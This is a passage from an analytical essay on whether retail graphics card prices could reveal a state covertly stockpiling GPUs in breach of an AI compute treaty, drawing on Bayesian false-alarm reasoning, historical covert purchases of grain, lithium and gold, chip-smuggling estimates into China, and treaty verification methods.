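Some of these entries are debatable. The mining booms count as silent only if we generously assume that the observer already knew how strongly card prices follow Ether's. The late 2024 alarm counts as separate only if the RTX 4090's price had fallen back after 2023.

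German prices from the site 3DCenter show that the number of alarms also depends on when the alarm resets. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA & AMD GPU Prices Up 7% Since August in Germany* (2021) reported that prices for Nvidia's cards peaked at 304 per cent of list price in 2021 and then fell to about 150 per cent. TechSpot reported that they were back at 188 per cent by 31 October. They did not fall to about 110 per cent until the middle of 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU Price Decline Continues in Germany, Now Just 10% Over MSRP* (2022). An alarm that reset during the summer of 2021 would have sounded twice for one mining boom and given the all-clear while mining was still very profitable.

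### What an alarm is worth

Three alarms in ten years suggest a false alarm rate of roughly 30 per cent a year. To see what an alarm would then mean, the observer also needs a prior, the probability of a covert accumulation before looking at any prices. Bayes' rule combines them:

probability after an alarm = (prior × power) ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false alarm rate)

Suppose the prior probability of a covert accumulation is 1 per cent a year and the detection power is 50 per cent. In 10,000 years, 100 would contain a covert accumulation, and the alarm would sound in 50 of them. At a false alarm rate of 30 per cent, it would also sound in 2,970 of the other 9,900 years. The alarm would be real in 50 of 3,020 cases, or 1.7 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 5 per cent would leave 495 false alarms and raise the share of real alarms to 9 per cent.

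For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.5 per cent, or one false alarm in 200 years. Better detection power helps much less. Even if the detector caught every real case, a 5 per cent false alarm rate would still make five out of six alarms false.

The prior matters just as much as the false alarm rate. If other evidence had already raised the probability of bulk accumulation to 10 per cent, an alarm from a detector with 50 per cent power and a 5 per cent false alarm rate would raise it to 53 per cent. A year without an alarm is weak evidence against accumulation. With the same detector, it would lower a prior of 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

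### Why nobody can measure the detection power

The 50 per cent detection power in this example is an assumption. Detection power is the share of covert purchases that set off the alarm, and there is no direct way to check it because there are no known cases to count. The number of false alarms is uncertain for the same reason. If one of the seven shortages did conceal a state purchase, a correct alarm is listed in the table as a false one. A quiet year may also have contained a purchase that the alarm missed.

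An analyst could add 11 per cent to three months of old prices and see how often the alarm sounds. That would test the statistics, but not whether a real purchase raises prices by 11 per cent. An inspectorate could test that by secretly buying 30,000 cards and reselling them later, but this would tie up tens of millions of dollars and provide only one data point.

A real buyer would also adapt. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per test, the alarm has a 98 per cent chance of catching 30,000 cards bought over three months in a quiet market with independent noise. Spreading the purchases over 24 months lowers the chance to 39 per cent. Also splitting them among four models with similar sales lowers it to 17 per cent, even if the observer combines all four price series correctly. If the buyer does both in a disturbed market, the chance is about 8 per cent, close to the false alarm rate.

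Buyers can also exploit the detector's design. One who knows which cards are in the control series can buy some of those too, which shrinks the remainder. If the observer recalculates the normal price every year, the price increase from a slow purchase gradually becomes part of it.

The buyer can see the same public prices as the observer, so they can calculate the running total and stop buying whenever it nears the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would help a little, but a cautious buyer could assume a low one.

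## What covert state buying did to other markets

Nobody has confirmed a covert state purchase behind any of the graphics card shortages, so evidence of how such purchases affect prices has to come from other markets. Governments have secretly bought grain, bomb materials and gold, and some of these purchases later became public.

### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

In July and August 1972 the Soviet trading agency Exportkhleb bought more than a quarter of that year's American wheat crop. The US Department of Agriculture, which was subsidising the sales, did not realise how much Exportkhleb was buying. *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*, a 1974 General Accounting Office audit for a member of Congress, lists the six sellers.

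| Seller | Wheat sold (million bushels) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Grain | 196.6 | 46% |
| Louis Dreyfus | 82.7 | 19% |
| Cargill | 73.5 | 17% |
| Cook Industries | 33.1 | 8% |
| Bunge | 22.0 | 5% |
| Garnac | 20.2 | 5% |
| Total | 428.1 | 100% |

The total is about 11.7 million tonnes, worth roughly $700 million. The Soviet Union was also buying maize and soybeans, and it bought from Canada and France.

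According to Fialka, a reporter for the *Washington Star*, two Soviet teams arrived in Washington at the end of June. One negotiated a grain credit agreement with American officials while the other telephoned grain companies from a hotel suite and arranged to meet each one separately. Cargill's chief trader recalled that the buyers kept talking about maize and barley, and changed the subject when he mentioned wheat.

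The credit agreement, signed on 8 July, committed the Soviet Union to buying at least $200 million of American grain in the first year, but it spent more than three times that amount on wheat alone.

Exporters regarded their sales as confidential, according to World Perspectives' *Catching Up on Exports Sales*, so each knew only its own part. Continental knew about nearly half of the wheat and Garnac knew about a twentieth. A company that knew the total would have bought wheat in advance, but GAO found no sign that the sellers had prepared for it. On 4 July, the day before the first sale, the five companies that opened their books (Louis Dreyfus refused) had together sold 6.5 million bushels more hard winter wheat than they had bought. They then sold the Soviet Union 316 million bushels at fixed prices and had to buy much of it in a rising market. Their results ranged from a profit of 2 cents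 a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents.

### A slow rise, then a jump

The price of hard winter wheat at American ports rose 7 per cent, from $1.69 a bushel on 5 July, the day of the first sale, to $1.81 on 2 August. In a quiet graphics card market, a rise of that size would not trigger an alarm set at two standard deviations. Over the next three trading days, wheat jumped 13 per cent to $2.05. By 18 September it had reached $2.49, 47 per cent above its 5 July price.

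The price reacted late partly because the exporters sold wheat before buying it, and did not finish buying enough to cover their sales until late September. There was also a lot of wheat in storage. *The Russian Wheat Deal* (Luttrell, 1973) puts the stocks left over from earlier harvests at 865 million bushels, more than half a year's use.

The subsidy hid the rise in the domestic wheat price from anyone watching export prices. The American government paid exporters the difference between the domestic price and a target of about $1.63, so the payment grew as wheat became more expensive. Until 2 August, the price after subsidy stayed within 2 cents of $1.64.

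Even after the jump, traders badly underestimated how much further wheat prices would rise. On 15 August they were paying $1.85 for wheat to be delivered the following May, only a few cents above the current price by Luttrell's measure. In May, wheat cost $2.71.

Soviet buying was only one cause of that increase. Luttrell also blames poor harvests elsewhere, a collapse in Peruvian fish meal (an animal feed), changes in exchange rates and rapid growth in the American money supply. Other countries, worried about their own supplies, rushed to buy too. American wheat exports for the year were about 1.2 billion bushels, 550 million more than the Department of Agriculture had projected. Soviet purchases could account for at most 430 million of the difference.

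### What officials knew

American intelligence had a good count of the purchases while wheat was still fairly cheap. *Soviet Grain, an Intelligence Failure?* (Marshall, 1973), a set of memos to Henry Kissinger, lists what the CIA reported and when. In March 1972 the agency thought it almost certain that the Soviet Union would buy more than the 3.5 million tonnes it had already ordered for the coming year. On 19 July it passed on unconfirmed reports of 4 million tonnes of American wheat and 5 million of maize. By 11 August it had counted 21.6 million tonnes of grain and soybeans from all countries, and by October about 28 million.

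The Soviet Union's motive for buying wheat was public. CIA's *Washington Star Articles, "Big Soviet Wheat Deal," Parts 1 and 2* (1972), an internal memo checking Fialka's reporting, mentions an unclassified American dispatch from Moscow, dated 26 June, which said that a third of the winter grain had been destroyed and that more wheat purchases might follow. Fialka accused the Department of Agriculture of suppressing crop reports. The CIA disputed this for one of them, a telegram whose figures the Department had used in an unclassified report within nine days.

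Marshall's preliminary conclusion was that communication had failed. The main CIA analysts had estimated Soviet needs fairly accurately, but their written warnings were weak, and the Department of Agriculture preferred its own sources. The department had spent decades trying to get rid of surplus grain, so it welcomed a large customer.

Large grain traders also had to report their positions to the Department's own Commodity Exchange Authority, but the officials who ran the subsidy programme did not receive the reports. GAO thought that comparing them would have revealed the unusual sales sooner. However, the reports on physical grain came only weekly and did not separate exports from domestic business.

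Congress responded in 1973 by making exporters report their foreign sales every week. GAO's *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978) concluded that the system had not worked as an early warning. A separate 1975 agreement required the Soviet Union to tell the United States if its purchases went above 8 million tonnes a year. Even so, Soviet purchases surprised American officials again. According to Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting*, Soviet agents bought through European companies and the European subsidiaries of American dealers, and the agreement did not require them to report those purchases.

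### Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

In the grain case, the sellers' profits revealed almost nothing. Suppliers' share prices were more informative in the early 1950s, when Armen Alchian, an economist at the research institute RAND, wanted to know which metal American engineers were using in the new hydrogen bomb. The engineers would not tell him, so he used a government yearbook to list the companies that produced the likely candidates, then looked up their share prices. Only Lithium Corporation of America's had risen sharply. Alchian circulated a memo naming lithium, and RAND made him withdraw it.

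The memo is lost, but Newhard reconstructed the study in *The stock market speaks* (*Journal of Corporate Finance*, 2014), using the 1954 *Minerals Yearbook* and share prices from the *Wall Street Journal*. Newhard excluded companies such as DuPont and Westinghouse because they were so large and diversified that one metal would hardly affect their shares. That left four producers to compare with each other and with the Dow Jones index.

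| Company or index | Candidate metal | Change, 31 December 1953 to 26 February 1954 | Change over 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +73% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | +10% | +64% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | +2% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | None | +5% | +43% |

Alchian's identification of the metal proved correct on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel. The price of lithium itself would have been a poor clue to the bomb's fuel, because it was lower in 1954 than in 1952.

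It is much less clear that the stock market gave the secret away. Alchian remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before he wrote the memo in January. In Newhard's data, the shares ended December at $5.125 and did not pass $13 until 23 March, three weeks after the test. The December price was 46 per cent above September's low of $3.50, but roughly the same as at the start of the year.

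On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb. Investors who bought after that may just have been reacting to the report. Lithium also had a growing civilian market in greases and ceramics. In November 1953 the company reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year earlier, which could also explain a rise in its share price.

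Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, retested the inference using only prices from 1953. Struby estimated each share's normal return from January to July, then added up the departures from that return from August onwards. Lithium Corporation's excess return became statistically significant in mid-November, before the company published its earnings, but it was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level if the comparison period ended in June instead of July. When Struby also used data from after the test to estimate normal returns, the excess was generally insignificant until the end of March 1954.

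*Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that event-study estimates are unreliable when the model of normal returns is wrong, especially over long periods and in volatile markets. The estimate for Lithium Corporation's shares in 1954 covers a long period in a volatile market.

Alchian may also have found the right metal by luck. With four candidates, picking the best-performing share would be right one time in four, and the story would not be retold if he had wrongly picked thallium.

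### China's unreported gold

A central bank can hide gold purchases by leaving them out of its published reserves. The People's Bank of China reported 1,054 tonnes in April 2009 and next updated the figure in July 2015, to 1,658. The difference averages just under 100 tonnes a year, a little over 2 per cent of the world's supply from mines and recycling.

Anyone watching the gold price would have seen no sign of heavy state buying. The price fell by more than a third between its 2011 peak and mid-2015, though the bank did not say when in those six years it had bought.

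Analysts who try to estimate such purchases mostly look at quantities. One method starts with the world's gold supply and subtracts jewellery, industrial use, private investment and reported central bank purchases. The count of missing cards uses the same kind of subtraction and has the same problem with errors. If the supply estimate is 2 per cent too high, the remainder will include more than 80 tonnes of gold that doesn't exist, almost as much as China's average hidden purchases in a year. The method also can't show who holds the remainder, which could belong to several central banks or to rich families who like privacy.

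The other method uses trade data. Central banks usually hold bars of about 12.5 kilograms, while Chinese jewellers and savers mostly buy smaller ones, so shipments of large bars from London to China suggest official buying. But commercial banks can import large bars and have them recast into smaller ones. China is also the world's largest gold miner, and its central bank can buy domestic gold, which import data would miss. The two methods can therefore produce very different totals for the same year.

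### How the cases compare

| | Soviet grain | Lithium for bombs | Chinese gold, 2009–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the market | 28% of the 1972 US wheat crop | Over half of lithium output by 1961, lower at first | About 2% of yearly world supply |
| Sellers | Six exporters | Three main US producers | Many mines, refiners and dealers |
| Delay before outsiders noticed | About five weeks for the CIA's large count | About two and a half years, from the decision to make lithium for bombs to the newspaper report | Up to six years for the amount |
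| What gave it away | Quantities first, then price | Press reports, perhaps share prices | The buyer's own announcement |

The Soviet grain purchase was much larger relative to its market than a card stockpile would be. If one top model sells 60,000 cards a month, as in the earlier illustration, a stockpile of 30,000 is about 4 per cent of a year's supply. A purchase on the Soviet scale would be about 200,000 cards. Even with a purchase that large, the wheat price had risen only 7 per cent after four weeks, when an alarm would have been most useful.

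Card prices should react faster than wheat prices did, because shops and distributors don't hold half a year's supply and no government subsidises graphics cards to keep their export price down. But the main Soviet trick would still work. A state could agree fixed prices with several distributors at once, without any of them knowing about the others, and leave them to find the cards. The price would then rise after the state had secured its order.

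The later purchases through Europe suggest that reporting rules may not solve this problem. Monthly sales figures from board makers would show a shipment to a dealer in a third country, but the real customer could be elsewhere.

Share prices look less promising as a signal of bulk card buying. Lithium Corporation had sales of $2.3 million in 1953, so a government order could greatly increase them. At list price, 30,000 RTX 5090s would add only about 0.05 per cent to the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026. Investors might notice the effect on a small listed company that makes server coolers or converts cards, if one exists.

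The Soviet Union's grain purchases were easier to anticipate than a state's purchases of gaming GPUs might be. Foreigners could see that the Soviet crop had failed and that the country would need to buy grain abroad, so they had good reason to think bulk buying was likely before any price moved. A state's demand for more computing power is harder to observe. The Soviet buyers also needed secrecy for only a few weeks, because the grain would be loaded onto ships in American ports, whereas a state hiding an AI cluster would need secrecy for years.

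### The purchases nobody discovered

These three cases are a biased sample because they include only covert purchases that were discovered. Large purchases are presumably easier to discover than small ones. Suppose states have made 100 covert purchases, 20 large and 80 small, and outsiders discover 90 per cent of the large ones but only 5 per cent of the small ones. They would know of 18 large purchases and 4 small ones. Most known cases would then involve a big buyer and a disturbed market, although outsiders would have missed 78 of the 100 purchases.

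The delays are biased in the same way. We can't yet measure the delay for purchases that are still hidden, so the average from known cases is too short. China's gold is a partial exception because its central bank chose to publish the amount. Without that announcement, outsiders would still be guessing at six years of buying. The announced figure may also be incomplete.

Historians could reduce the bias by starting from declassified procurement records instead of price spikes. They would list every secret purchase in the records and check whether each one left a trace in the market. The share that did would be a first real estimate of detection power. The sample would still be incomplete, because states do not declassify everything, but it would not be limited to purchases that someone had already noticed.

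## Evidence that identifies the buyer

A price alarm can indicate a card model, a rough date and sometimes a country. Before accusing a state of covert accumulation, an inspectorate would also have to find out who bought the cards, where they went and what they are running.

What the buyer uses the cards for matters less under some agreements than others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors enforcing a cap on computing capacity only need to check for large undeclared clusters, whatever the chips are doing. The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty works much the same way, so a hidden hall of 30,000 gaming cards would break it even if the cards had only rendered films. If an agreement restricted only training, inspectors would have to examine the machines to find out whether they had been used for it.

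The closest real parallel is the smuggling of data-centre GPUs into China, where investigators have spent years on the first two questions.

### How many chips smugglers brought into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated how much restricted computing capacity had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. It made one estimate from chips leaving legitimate supply chains (diversion) and another from chips on sale in China (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

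To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000, or 282,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, made up nearly nine-tenths of that capacity. Epoch AI then lowered the figure because some allegations may be false, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

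The second adjustment matters far more. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion had been detected. Dividing 282,000 by those rates gives a range of about 350,000 to 2.8 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based its central value of 25 per cent partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, a method taken from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 vendors sold 1,600 chips each, the total would be 120,000. The lowest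 figures give fewer than 8,000 chips and the highest give 1.8 million, though the vendors are unlikely to all be at the same end of the range.

| Estimate | Median (H100-equivalents, 8-bit) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's combined interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, and its top is more than five times its bottom, even though Epoch AI had indictments, sales contracts and interviews with smugglers to work from. On the same 8-bit basis, 30,000 RTX 4090s are about 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than a hundredth of that width. An analyst with only shop prices cannot credibly estimate a stockpile to the nearest few thousand cards.

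### Tenders and trade records

Public records can identify individual buyers, but they miss most of the chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

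If the records are accurate, both numbers are minimums, and the true figures could be far higher. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named, and its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains that buyers often hide them inside large orders covering many products and vendors. A fully secret programme would presumably not publish a tender at all.

The floors are very low. At Scher and colleagues' price, $13.4 million would buy about 430 H100s. Even with the 56 university chips added, the total is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate.

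Tenders are still useful because they usually name the buyer. A missing name can also be a clue, because redacted buyers in official procurement data are generally sensitive, state-controlled organisations, according to The Wire China. But tenders seldom show where the hardware came from. Baptista reported for Reuters in March 2026 that four Chinese universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips, but it was unclear how the servers had reached them. Searching tenders also takes a lot of work. For a *New York Times* investigation in 2024, C4ADS went through more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

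National trade statistics cover much more than tenders do, but they don't identify buyers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It is visible because Chinese customs recorded the imports, and customs had little reason not to, since selling these chips is legal in China. A state hiding a stockpile from treaty inspectors would have good reason to leave them out. Even if the records were accurate, 30,000 RTX 5090s at list price would be only 2 per cent of the Malaysian gap.

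### The chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres

An inventory check compares what a known customer bought with what is on its premises. According to the press investigation that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

Comparing the import records with the site visits showed that 50,000 GPUs were unaccounted for and identified a company to ask about them. Either source alone would have shown only a large customer or a company with a lot of servers.

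Some of the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia hadn't visited, so they were not necessarily smuggled. Epoch AI's model gives a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that went to China. It is also unclear who ultimately controls Megaspeed. C4ADS traced owners who "may have ties" to China, but that finding does not identify a state buyer.

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The US Commerce Department blacklisted the company on 23 November 2026, and Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country was still investigating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The authorities had a named importer and a partial inventory, but they had still not settled the case 17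 months after the sales stopped.

### Which methods work for gaming cards

Most of these methods work worse for gaming cards, because the cards are legal almost everywhere and anyone can buy them in small lots.

| Method | Data-centre GPUs | Gaming GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting vendors | Every open seller of restricted chips is a lead | Most sellers are ordinary shops |
| Reading tenders | Restricted chips stand out when named | Small purchases look routine |
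| Comparing trade records | Large sums in a few categories | Small sums in broad categories |
| Checking inventories | Nvidia visits some large customers | Hardly anyone checks after a sale |
| Interviewing insiders | Useful | Equally useful, and perhaps more people know |

C4ADS found a tender in which Shanghai Maritime University asked for ten RTX 4090 gaming cards and two data-centre GPUs to control a container terminal remotely. In October 2026, American authorities arrested the head of a California technology company over an alleged scheme to smuggle more than $300 million of Nvidia servers to China. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes false paperwork and routes through Malaysia and Singapore. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme* (Connor, 2026) reports that the case also involves gaming cards.

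Buying in small lots avoids the checks that large orders attract. Epoch AI describes a broker's $120 million order of data-centre GPUs that was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. A state could instead collect 30,000 RTX 4090s through 3,000 purchases of ten cards, with each purchase costing about $16,000 at list price.

Counting vendors might work better if investigators focused on the workshops that convert gaming cards for servers, but the result would be imprecise. If 3 to 15 workshops each converted 1,000 to 4,000 cards a month, the monthly total could be between 3,000 and 60,000. The workshops' customer lists would be more useful than the total, although a state could avoid using workshops.

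The random checks on sales that Aarne and Petrie suggest look more promising. Scher and colleagues propose similar spot checks for AI chips. Suppose a state buys 30,000 cards over two years, while the market sells the 1.44 million assumed earlier. The state's cards would be about 2 per cent of the total, so a random sample of 100 would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. The price alarm had at best a 39 per cent chance of detecting the same slow purchase.

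The inspector has to visit the recorded buyer, ask to see the card and recognise it, because a front company's invoice looks like any other. Some innocent buyers will be unable to show their cards because they sold them for cash and have forgotten to whom.

### Where price monitoring would fit

Scher and colleagues list eleven ways to locate chips, but watching retail prices isn't one of them. The closest is black-market monitoring, which covers smuggling networks, informal resale and chip repair shops. For checks on other countries, they rate it very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. A stockpile of 30,000 RTX 4090s would fall within that range. They rate monitoring electricity use as helpful only from about 10,000 H100-equivalents upwards, and satellites as unreliable at 1,000.

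Prices could help investigators of the black market decide where to start. If the premium on one GPU model rises first in one city, they can ask traders there who is buying. In 2023, for example, traders in Shenzhen already knew about the hoarding.

Forensic accounting would trace the payments. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares this to catching people who split bank transfers to stay under a reporting limit. Rahman thinks large purchases are easy to detect when private companies make them in market economies, but a state can pay through its own ministries or banks. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, write that many purchases have legitimate uses and suggest that whistleblowers could help inspectors interpret the transactions.

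Researchers disagree about how useful whistleblowers would be against a state. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for finding clusters of every size above the treaty limit, and their draft treaty would give informants and their families asylum. Rahman rates their effectiveness as high against private groups but low against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another. The asylum offer helps only people who can leave the country or get a message out.

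A gaming-card stockpile would involve many potential informants. If one technician can assemble five eight-card machines a day, 15 technicians would need ten weeks to assemble machines for 30,000 cards. The work would also involve buyers, drivers and electricians, though not all of these people would need to know what the machines were for.

Inspections on request would provide the best evidence, but a price alarm could not justify one by itself because it doesn't show where the GPUs are. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a country could raise a concern based on the alarm, and the suspected state would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days. An inspection would require credible information and the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, after which the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 inspections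 a year.

The Council's first members would be the United States and China. If "consensus" includes the suspected member, neither could be inspected without its own agreement, which is a serious weakness in the cases that matter most.

### Combining weak evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if there is a buildup, divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. For independent pieces of evidence, the ratios multiply:

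odds after the evidence = odds before × first ratio × second ratio × …

In the earlier example, the price alarm went off in 50 per cent of years with a buildup and 30 per cent of years without one, a ratio of 1.7. If a better model cut the false alarm rate to 5 per cent, the ratio would be 10. Suppose an unexplained gap in trade records has a ratio of 5 and a detailed account from an insider 20. The table starts from a prior probability of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, and adds each piece of evidence in turn.

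| Evidence so far | No price alarm system | Alarm with ratio 1.7 | Alarm with ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price alarm | 1% | 1.7% | 9% |
| And a trade gap | 5% | 8% | 34% |
| And an insider's account | 50% | 63% | 91% |

*Figures are the probability of a covert accumulation.*

The insider's evidence accounts for most of the rise in probability in every column. An alarm as unreliable as the one from 2017 to 2026 raises the final probability from 50 to 63 per cent, which is worthwhile if the data cost almost nothing. Combined with the other evidence, the better alarm would nearly settle the question.

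Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the inspectorate added a second alarm, based on stockouts of the same card, it would not be independent of the first, because a memory shortage would set off both. If each alarm has a ratio of 10 on its own, multiplying the two gives 100 and wrongly raises a prior of 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If the second alarm sounds in 90 per cent of the cases where the first is true and 80 per cent of the cases where it is false, it multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. The probability is then about 10 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent after the first alarm.

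Estimates can also agree because they share data or methods, which may not be obvious. Epoch AI found its smuggling estimate fairly close to those of CNAS and the analysis outlet ChinaTalk. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations.

Epoch AI's two methods also overlap. Some of the smuggled servers the *Financial Times* found on sale in China may be the same ones the Supermicro indictment describes leaving the United States. Averaging the two estimates narrows the combined interval, but if they share errors, the true uncertainty is wider than that interval.

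Once the price of a card makes the news, people also photograph pallets of it, reporters call traders, and officials reopen old tips. This extra searching turns up more suspicious-looking material whether or not there is a stockpile, so each find is weaker evidence than it would have been before the news coverage.

### Checking a tip against the price

Price data may be more useful for testing a specific accusation than for raising one. Suppose an informant says that a state bought 30,000 cards of one model in three months, during a quiet market, and inspectors think there is a 50 per cent chance that this is true. On the earlier assumptions, such a purchase would set off the alarm 98 per cent of the time. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the absence of an alarm would be about 48 times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. If there were no alarm, the probability that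 the claim is true would therefore fall from 50 per cent to about 2.

If the informant says the purchase took two years, the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence against it. The alarm would miss 61 per cent of such purchases, so its absence would lower the probability that the purchase happened only to 39 per cent. The absence of an alarm would also be weak evidence if the cards had come from an extra production run instead of from the shops' supply.

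### When to accuse

Whether to act depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the probability. Let p be the probability of a buildup, F the cost of acting when there is none, and M the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting is worthwhile when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If acting needlessly and failing to act are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50 per cent. If failing to act is 20 times worse, the threshold is about 5 per cent, and if it is 200 times worse, about 0.5 per cent.

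The more drastic the action, the stronger the evidence it should require. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verification body with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, then investigate particular organisations or sites, then use more intrusive checks. Pausing some of the state's AI clusters and imposing partial penalties come later. Asking a government for clarification is a small step, so even the 1.7 per cent probability after the unreliable price alarm might justify it. The 8 per cent probability after the trade gap could justify an audit of distributors. A public accusation should wait for evidence like the insider's account.

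A falsely accused state might have to open sensitive sites or face sanctions, and it could reasonably conclude that complying brings no protection. Scher and colleagues' draft permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, on credible evidence of a serious violation. False alarms also make the next warning easier to ignore, and three in ten years would be enough to discredit price monitoring.

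A missed buildup could be worse. A stockpile of 30,000 RTX 4090s could pass the draft treaty's training limit within about three weeks, so the training may be finished before the evidence is certain. Aarne and Petrie think such a stockpile matters little next to the world's legal computing capacity. People who agree would put M much lower and demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

Finding the cards would not prove that the government was involved, because they might belong to a company that had deceived it. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government that should have noticed a violation but didn't report it would then look complicit. The first request for clarification could also help show whether a government was involved. An innocent government has good reason to hand over its distributors' sales records, so stalling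 would give inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on graphics card prices.
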